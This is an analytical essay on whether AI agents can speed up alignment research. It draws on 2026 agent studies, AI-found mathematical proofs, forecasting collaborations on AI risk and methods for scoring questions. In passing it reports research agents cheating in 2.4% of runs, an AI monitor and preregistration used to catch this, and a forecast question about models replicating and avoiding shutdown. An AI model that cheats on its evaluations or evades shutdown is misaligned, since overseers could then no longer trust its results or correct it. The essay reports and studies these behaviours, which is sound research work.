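Variety of ideas had no visible effect this time. Across the ten failures, it stayed flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising, and how widely agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach adapted from an earlier paper. The result may differ from April's because the problems differed. Agents lose little by all following a good recipe from the literature, but in April they converged on poor approaches. Nobody has tested this explanation, though it matters for anyone designing a bet. If the insight side is right that the hard part of alignment has no good recipe yet, April's result is the better guide, and large teams of identical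 agents would waste much of their effort.

The study also used a form of preregistration. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper giving the method's motivation, training objective and data, and the system froze this text before any results existed. A separate AI monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. Freezing the text kept agents from inventing a rationale afterwards, but it didn't correct for picking the best of 150 scores. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of the runs and excluded those runs.

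Chen and colleagues also tried a production-grade model, with better results than in April. They had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit in which another AI tries to provoke bad behavior, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two models may differ more in other respects. Still, the April result alone does not prove that these methods fail on real systems.

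### Taste in experiments

Neither Anthropic study can show whether the agents succeeded by choosing well or by trying a lot, because the agents did both. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by limiting the computing time available for experiments. It defines experimental taste as efficiency, so a model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score has twice the taste of an expert who needs 40.

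Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight unpublished research tasks, such as training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. This limits how much programming skill affects the comparison. Each run gets at most 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same budget and coding assistant, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

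Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency in reaching expert-level results had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, measured without regard to computing time, had doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration.

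This undermines a common argument for the insight-bottleneck view, that models can run experiments but can't choose them. It also makes Anthropic's suggestion that volume might compensate for poor taste less necessary, at least for this kind of taste. The models still had weaknesses. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

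Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether models can tell which problems are worth solving, the judgement Wentworth thinks most of the field gets wrong. Their definition also treats taste as interchangeable with computing time, which suits tasks where enough trial and error reaches the same score. Someone who thinks insight is the bottleneck would say that no amount of trial and error is enough for some alignment problems.

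To check for new ideas, an AI model with web access sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, modifications of a known part, and inventions, which have at least one part that appears nowhere in the literature. It found no inventions. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found none either.

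The experts produced no inventions either, so the model's lack of them is weak evidence that AI cannot supply new ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified. The tasks evidently rewarded skilful combination, and 40 hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something and make it competitive. The result shows that a model can surpass good researchers without inventing anything, which is what the volume side would expect if most alignment work resembles these tasks.

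### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives much stronger evidence that AI can supply ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

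Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a similarly low figure from OpenAI of about $2,000 in total for ten results released in August.

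So the volume in October came mostly from the number of problems. In the rare-draw model, success seems to have come from a high p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, rather than from a huge number of attempts at each problem. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many failed attempts preceded most of the successes.

More famous results followed within weeks. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the work came with a Lean proof and that people found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n)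 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. This means that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, is fundamentally harder to compute than the determinant, a similar function. Scott Aaronson described the two proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), and both have Lean versions.

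Two laboratories solved the same long-open problems at nearly the same time, which would be very unlikely if each attempt had only a tiny chance, p, of succeeding. It is more plausible that p rose sharply at both companies, so collaborators can't safely estimate it from last year's models.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, while working with internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* (2026) lists a Lean version of the proof that took less than 48 hours to check. Because a human expert took part, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas alone than Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is.

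djbinder, a LessWrong user, also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a long search can succeed without much understanding. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

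Mathematicians who read the October papers found real ideas in them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers, and thinks mathematicians could do many new things with those ideas once they understood them. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick from one of his earlier papers in two of the solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer called the AI solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned to see the trick in two problems with so little in common.

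Under Jaffe and Sherburn's classification, using an old trick in an unexpected place would probably count as a combination or a modification. But many human breakthroughs come from importing tools from a distant field, and a definition of insight that excludes such work is hard to defend. The claim that AI cannot supply large ideas is therefore false for mathematics, and anyone who still makes it about alignment has to explain how alignment differs.

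People had already stated each of these problems precisely, often decades earlier, and had developed much of the theory that the proofs use. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, they were all "easy" problems because the goal was already specified. Many researchers on the insight side think alignment still lacks a specified goal. The proofs are consistent with that view, but they don't show that AI is unable to specify such goals, since nobody asked the models to.

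The proofs also don't settle whether alignment depends on a few large ideas. Someone who thinks it does, but who shares Christiano's hope that AI will work out the solution, would want laboratories to take the same next steps as the volume side would, but for a different reason.

### Problems without a checkable answer

In these experiments, agents use a score or a proof checker to choose which attempts to build on, and people use it to decide which results to believe. If either decision depends on unreliable judgement instead, success on checkable problems is a poor guide to what will happen, because extra attempts may produce more errors that nobody notices, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

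Lean can check that a proof is valid for the statement written in its language, but even in mathematics a person still has to read that statement and confirm that it is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. This is usually manageable because mathematical terms have exact definitions. For a statement such as "this system will not deceive its developers", agreeing on what to prove could be most of the research.

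In the first of two experiments on how models perform without a visible score, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks so that models knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and could not ask for it while they worked. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so the models might compare better with people who also lacked it. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing ones. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data was like and looked for similar public data, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results.

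This suggests that losing the score makes the models do worse but doesn't stop them from making progress. The experiment tested a mild version of the difficulty, though, because the researchers still had a correct score to measure the models' results against afterwards.

The second experiment had no correct score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. Researchers working alone agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Having them discuss the proposals in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised this to 68%. The team also dropped pairs of proposals with similar ratings, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of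 the time, and almost all the others were statistically close to guessing.

Opus 5 was among the models near chance, although it had roughly matched the best experts on those four TasteVal tasks when it could see its scores. A model can therefore be good at research with feedback and poor at predicting which research people will value. However, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

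The insight side can take this result as evidence that models lack the judgement needed to choose directions for the field. The volume side can answer that the researchers' own judgement looks shaky, so the models may not be missing much, and trying many proposals could work better than debating them. The benchmark compares models with researchers' preferences, so it can't show which reading is right. To find out whose judgement is better, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which succeed.

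Those who think volume is the limit also argue that progress could spread from checkable problems to ones that are harder to check. Carlsmith proposes using automated researchers for a huge amount of experimental work on ways of evaluating AI research, such as methods for supervising stronger models and for detecting hidden aims. Better evaluation would make it safer to automate work that people find hard to judge. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, the company could use it to train other agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research project is well planned.

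There is little evidence so far either way on whether this would work. The method would have to work on questions very unlike the ones the agents developed it on. The April methods transferred well to mathematics, only partly to code, and not measurably to the production model. Testing the method on vague questions would also require a reliable way to tell whether the judgements had improved.

Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise for a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure, and that some dangerous failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. The agents in the August study could make about 150 attempts per problem because each training run took half an hour. If each attempt took a week, the same five agents would need about 30 weeks to make 150 attempts, and choosing the right attempts would matter much more.

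## What earlier forecasting collaborations on AI risk achieved

Nobody asked the two sides in advance how they would interpret the results of 2026. The closest precedent for asking is from April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The participants searched for cruxes, and several of those they tested directly concern alignment research.

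### The 2023 collaboration

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

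The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Both groups argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls.

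The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly eleven of the most promising into forecast questions, 33 in total, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers wrote up four questions more rigorously, and participants spent about an hour on each of those.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two chances of catastrophe, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the person's overall forecast. For example, someone with an overall forecast of 25% who gives yes a 20% chance, and would drop to 5% after a yes, must rise to 30% after a no.

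By the end, the median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. In a final survey, the sceptics and the concerned group each listed the best arguments for both views, and the two groups' lists for each view largely matched. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and people can list an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

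One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

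The two participants in the example would still disagree whatever METR found. If it found these abilities, the gap between the two would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. If it did not find them, the concerned participant would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they expected to end up slightly closer.

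Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it after 2200. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the peer-reviewed account, covers two studies and describes the same pattern in its abstract, which is on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page. Neither group changed its long-term estimates, but the two groups' estimates were closer for 2500 and beyond than for 2100.

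The dispute about alignment research could hide a similar disagreement about dates. Two people might agree that researchers will solve alignment within fifty years, but disagree about whether AI labour can bring that forward to 2030. Collaborators would discover this if they asked how likely a solution is by each of several dates, but not if they asked only whether volume will be enough.

### The questions closest to alignment research

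Three of the quick questions were about progress in alignment, and a fourth was about AI's ability to solve famous problems in mathematics. The table gives the median answers reported by Rosenberg and colleagues. The figures in each row may come from different people, so they don't always average out exactly.

| Question, for 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk of catastrophe if no |
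|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers changing minds | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment solution | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| No violence LLM | Concerned | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI solving novel math problems | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

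The question "Alignment researchers changing minds" was whether at least three of five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares) would "say their p(existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100) has halved by 2030". It was the most informative question for the concerned group among those due to resolve by 2030. Each group had only eleven people, so much of the ranking of questions is noise, but this one stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants.

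It was also the question most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. One concerned participant put the risk at 30%, and would have lowered that to 15% if the answer was yes and raised it to about 34% if it was no. The sceptic in the same pair put the risk at one in a billion and would not have changed that either way. Both thought a yes was unlikely, so they expected the gap between them to grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

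The question "Alignment solution" was whether there would be a "theoretical in-principle solution to the alignment problem" which most people who had thought carefully about it agreed "should work". A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide. Both groups put the chance at 5%. Such a solution would have ended almost all of the concerned group's worry, but it would not have changed the median sceptic's view.

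Of all the questions, this one came closest to the insight-bottleneck view, because it describes a conceptual breakthrough. But it couldn't have tested that view, because its wording doesn't specify how the solution would be found. The solution could come from one researcher working alone, which would support the insight view, or from ten thousand agents, which would support the volume view.

"No violence LLM" required a language model that would never describe violence, whatever its users typed, and would still do well on a wide range of tasks. Its makers would have to show this through "robust theoretical reasoning" as well as tests. Several concerned participants said the theoretical part was what would reassure them, because it would mean that researchers had come to understand these models much better.

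### Why these questions moved only one group

The participants' written reasons explain most of the difference. The concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that failing to solve it could well be fatal, so a solution would have removed most of their reason to worry. The sceptics thought that killing every human is extremely difficult and that extinction would require a long series of failures within a short time, so to them a solution would only have made a very unlikely event slightly less likely. Some sceptics also expected people to solve alignment anyway.

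The groups also trusted different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the five researchers would not have changed their forecast. One of them saw little reason to follow researchers whose arguments had not been convincing so far. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence.

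A collaboration on what limits alignment research would have the same problem if it used the same panel. Soares and Ngo have both argued that insight is important, and Christiano has also published views on the subject. People who think volume is the limit would have little reason to accept the panel's verdict.

The 2023 project's sceptics also moved so little for a mathematical reason, which is that starting out almost certain leaves little room to expect a large change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone who gives the volume-bottleneck view a 20% chance, by contrast, can expect up to a 25% chance of reaching 80%. Organisers who want to see people change their minds should therefore recruit participants who disagree clearly but aren't almost certain.

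### The mathematics question in late 2026

"AI solving novel math problems" asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving any unsolved Millennium Prize problem, any unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. The system would count as responsible if people had found the "key pieces of a solution" by prompting it. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, would decide whether this had happened.

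Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The problem is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay list. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

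The only real doubt about the Riemann proof is who supplied the key ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), drawing on Alpöge's own account, reports that he started in a simpler setting and steered the search towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he discovered the proof "working with Claude". The criteria don't require the AI to have worked alone, so the answer is almost certainly yes, more than three years early. A panel that wanted AI to have found most of the important ideas could still hesitate over the Riemann proof and consider Navier–Stokes instead.

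The sceptics had given this twice the probability that the concerned group did, so their forecast was better. That may seem surprising, since the people most worried about AI would presumably expect the fastest progress. But these were ten-minute forecasts, so a single one is weak evidence.

By the groups' own estimates from 2023, the result would have changed their forecasts very little. The median concerned participant would now be slightly less worried, and the median sceptic would be at 0.12%. Both groups had thought the event unlikely, but it was never much of a crux for the question they were debating. It is more relevant to the claim that AI can't supply large ideas, but even there a bet on the same wording would not have shown how many attempts the proof took.

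### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The 2023 project followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when no result will soon show whether they are wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, which fits this explanation.

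If Karger and colleagues are right, people should forecast more carefully when experiments can settle a dispute within a year or two. One reason for doubt is that, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear weapons. Their AI forecasts evidently reflected a general outlook as well as their beliefs about AI. People may likewise bring to alignment a general belief about whether science advances through great ideas or through steady work, and a few experiments with AI agents may not shift it.

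Many of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's accuracy report, published later that year, found that superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance by 2025 and experts had given it 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

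These forecasts were poor, but they aren't four separate failures, because scores on all four tests depend on how quickly language models improve in general. Anyone who underestimated that would have missed on every one. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, and people's short-term accuracy had no clear relationship to how much risk they expected by 2100. A good record on benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about what limits alignment research.

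In 2025 the institute also began surveying a standing panel of AI experts. Their median forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year later. The experts had thought the event more likely than not, so the early result doesn't make their forecast wrong. But if they had spread the 60% evenly over the period, they would have given the event about a 4% chance each year and less than a 10% chance by the end of 2026.

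Most of these errors are in the same direction. A threshold that looks ambitious when collaborators set it may be routine before the experiment ends, in which case the result won't distinguish between their positions. It is safest to ask about several thresholds at once, including some that both sides consider out of reach.

### The Olympiad bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would become powerful gradually, as Christiano expected, or in a sudden jump. In late 2021 they looked for a nearer event they also disagreed about, and found one in the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano recorded the terms on LessWrong in February 2022. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

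Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. He wrote a rule for choosing that problem, to prevent disputes afterwards. Problem 6 would normally count, but problem 3 would replace it if, for example, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. This was the case in 2024, so problem 3 counted. A Google DeepMind system failed it but solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. Without the rule, the two men could have argued at length about the result.

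In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. That was enough for gold, so Yudkowsky had made the better forecast about the medal. Christiano had given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest that year.

Christiano had written that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if he won, meaning that observers should double the odds they give to Yudkowsky's view, because he had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who began at 50% would go up to 67%, but would have gone down only to about 48% if no AI had won gold. Observers could learn something substantial from the bet only if the less likely result occurred.

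The result did little to settle whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. DeepMind's system had won silver in 2024, one point short of gold, so someone who expects gradual progress might have predicted the gold that followed. Christiano had misjudged how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but that doesn't show he was wrong about the pattern of improvement. Yudkowsky hadn't derived his 16% from a theory of sudden jumps, either. Christiano thought Yudkowsky found the future harder to predict and so spread his probabilities more widely.

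Christiano said in advance how far a loss would move him on the larger question, from about a 30% chance of a sudden take-off to about 50%, which most people who bet on AI don't do. A bet on alignment research would have to go further to be more informative than this one, with each side also explaining why its forecast follows from its view. If someone who thinks research is limited by insight gives agents a 10% chance of solving a problem only because it looks long and tedious, the agents' success would not test that view.

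### Using these lessons in a shorter dispute

The 2023 participants tried to learn about 2100 from events before 2030, less than a tenth of the way there. Much of what they disagreed about could only happen after 2030. Collaborators on alignment research can test part of their main question directly and then see whether people change their minds as they said they would.

That check is worth making because people predict their own reactions poorly. Most of the concerned participants in 2023 expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered those forecasts within weeks because policymakers were paying more attention to AI.

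Ten minutes per question is also too little. The organisers asked one question twice, about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. After about an hour's thought, the figure was 17%, which is lower than the group's estimate if they didn't. Collaborators who had built an experiment on the ten-minute answers would have wrongly treated the disasters as a sign of higher risk.

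Members of the same group can also disagree about what a result would mean. One in-depth question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

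The same could easily happen with a question such as whether AI agents will write most alignment papers by 2028. One person on the insight side might see a yes as evidence against their side, and another as proof that the field was producing papers instead of progress. Each participant therefore has to write down which side a yes would support, as well as a probability, and a question needs rewriting if people on the same side disagree about what a yes would support. Writing down a starting belief is also useful in itself. On 80,000 Hours' *#200*, Ezra Karger, who co-led both projects, said that people in debates about these risks rarely state theirs.

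Adversarial collaborations in other fields suggest what a well-run project can expect. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in this last group had learned when each side's theory holds, without either side winning. The survey covered only completed projects, so the success rate among all projects, including those that broke down, is probably lower.

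## Scoring a question by how well it separates the views

Collaborators can judge how well a question separates the two views before they try to answer it, whereas they can score people's accuracy only afterwards. They first estimate the probability of a yes if the insight-bottleneck view is right, and the probability of a yes if the volume-bottleneck view is right. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a yes. If the answer is yes, an observer multiplies their old odds in favor of the insight view by this ratio to get their new odds.

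### What an observer would learn

Suppose an observer gives the two views even odds, and the collaborators are considering three hypothetical questions. The first is whether AI agents will solve, within a fixed budget, a problem that the insight side chose as hard. The second is whether agents will beat the record on a public safety benchmark. The third is whether they will produce a new theory of alignment that both sides accept.

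| Question | Chance of yes, insight view | Chance of yes, volume view | Observer's belief in volume view after yes | After no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 10% | 70% | 87.5% | 25% | 0.30 bits |
| Benchmark | 60% | 70% | 54% | 43% | 0.01 bits |
| New theory | 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 47% | 0.04 bits |

If the two views start at even odds and agents solve the hard problem, the likelihood ratio is 7 in favour of the volume view, which raises its probability to 87.5%. If agents fail, the ratio is 3 in favour of the insight view, because failure has a 90% chance on that view and a 30% chance on the volume view. The probability of the volume view then falls to 25%.

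The last column combines both outcomes. For someone who gives a view probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. It is 0.54 bits after a yes to the hard-problem question and 0.81 after a no. The observer expects a yes 40% of the time, so the average uncertainty left is 0.70 bits, and the expected information is the other 0.30.

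People might be willing to bet on the benchmark question, but the collaborators would need nearly forty independent questions like it to learn as much as they would from the hard-problem question. A yes on the new-theory question would be the strongest evidence, at 20 to 1, but the observer expects a no about 95% of the time, and a no would provide almost no evidence. Such questions are worth registering if answering them takes no effort. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues listed events like this separately, as "red flags" and "green flags".

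Each of the two probabilities has to assume that one of the views is right. Someone who is 80% confident in the insight view, and accepts the 10% and 70% in the table, will forecast a 22% chance that agents solve the hard problem. Someone equally confident in the volume view will forecast 58%. The ratio of those forecasts is 2.6, while the ratio of the probabilities in the table is 7. Each participant should therefore answer twice, once supposing their own view is right and once supposing it is wrong.

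### What one participant would learn

Real participants rarely start at even odds. The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn, given what that person already believes. Write U for the larger claim, C for a yes to the question, and K(q, p) for the size of a move from probability p to probability q:

K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is then

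P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U)).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. She would have to lower it to 15.7% if it didn't, so that the weighted average of the two forecasts stays at 20%. Using base-10 logarithms, the upward move scores 0.00797 and the downward move 0.00267. Their average, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0045.

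That number is about 2% of the most she could learn. The maximum is her present uncertainty about the catastrophe, 0.217 in the same units, which would be fully resolved if she learned whether it will happen. For the observer at even odds, the value of information in base 2 equals the expected information in the table, and the hard-problem question would resolve 30% of that observer's uncertainty.

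By this standard, most questions about AI are weak. In 2023, the best available question resolved about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and almost 10% of the median sceptic's. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had eight skilled forecasters rate how informative questions would be about the risk of human extinction from AI. A popular question about whether OpenAI would solve the alignment of superintelligence resolved 0.28% of the uncertainty on average. Questions for 2030 that the researchers developed from expert interviews were about nine times as informative as popular ones. An experiment on alignment research should do better, since its result doesn't have to inform forecasts for 2100.

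A question has no value to someone whose belief wouldn't change whatever the answer. In the data accompanying *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's code for the 2023 study, a participant under the alias Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and keeps it there if AI-driven cyberattacks become common. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps without help, so a count of AI-written alignment papers might not change beliefs either.

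The calculation also exposes contradictions. Suppose someone gives the volume view a 20% probability, gives a yes a 50% chance, and would raise the volume view to 60% after a yes. The last two numbers imply a probability of at least 30% for the volume view, which contradicts the 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped thirteen forecasts (2%) as incoherent. The institute's free software package, *voivod*, has one function for people who gave three numbers and another for people who also gave their probability after a no. Asking for the fourth number is better because it shows whether the participant has considered what a no would mean.

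*CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well language models choose informative questions, warns that different measures can rank the same questions differently. In the table above, the observer expects to move by an average of 5 percentage points on the benchmark question and 4.75 on the new theory, so the benchmark question scores slightly higher in points. In bits, the new theory scores about five times as high as the benchmark question, because logarithms give more weight to moves that end near certainty. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their forecasters were moving between very small probabilities, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change of mind than going from 15% to 18%.

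### Why a question can widen disagreement

Two people can each learn a lot from an answer and still end up further apart. The value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues define disagreement as K(a, b) + K(b, a), where a and b are the two people's probabilities for U. This equals the difference between the probabilities times the difference between the log odds. The researchers weight the two possible answers by a compromise forecast, whose odds of a yes are the square root of the product of the two people's odds.

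Suppose Ines gives the volume view 20% and Viktor gives it 80%, and both accept the table's figures for the hard problem. Their disagreement is 0.72 in base-10 units. If agents solve the problem, Ines moves to 64% and Viktor to 97%, and their disagreement falls to 0.40. If agents fail, Ines moves to 8% and Viktor to 57%, and their disagreement falls to 0.60. Ines gives the agents a 22% chance of solving the problem and Viktor gives them 58%, for a compromise of 38%. Weighting the two outcomes by that compromise gives an expected disagreement of 0.52. The expected drop of 0.20 is the question's value of discrimination, so the question should remove 28% of their dispute.

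Now suppose the question is whether a panel of theorists will endorse a new research programme. Ines and Viktor both give endorsement a 20% chance. Ines would rise to 60% if the panel endorsed the programme and fall to 10% if it didn't, but Viktor doesn't trust the panel and would stay at 80% either way. The gap between them would shrink to 20 points or grow to 70, and the expected gap is still 60. On the logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement rises from 0.72 to 0.89, so the value of discrimination is −0.17.

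This happens because each person's possible later beliefs average out to their current one. Two people can therefore expect a question to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree on how likely a yes is. If they agree, they should usually expect the gap to grow on the logarithmic measure. The 2023 results fit this. Both groups gave a 5% chance to a theoretical solution to alignment, and the median pair expected that question to push them further apart. The question about replication and avoiding shutdown, which brought pairs together, had median forecasts of 1% and 25%.

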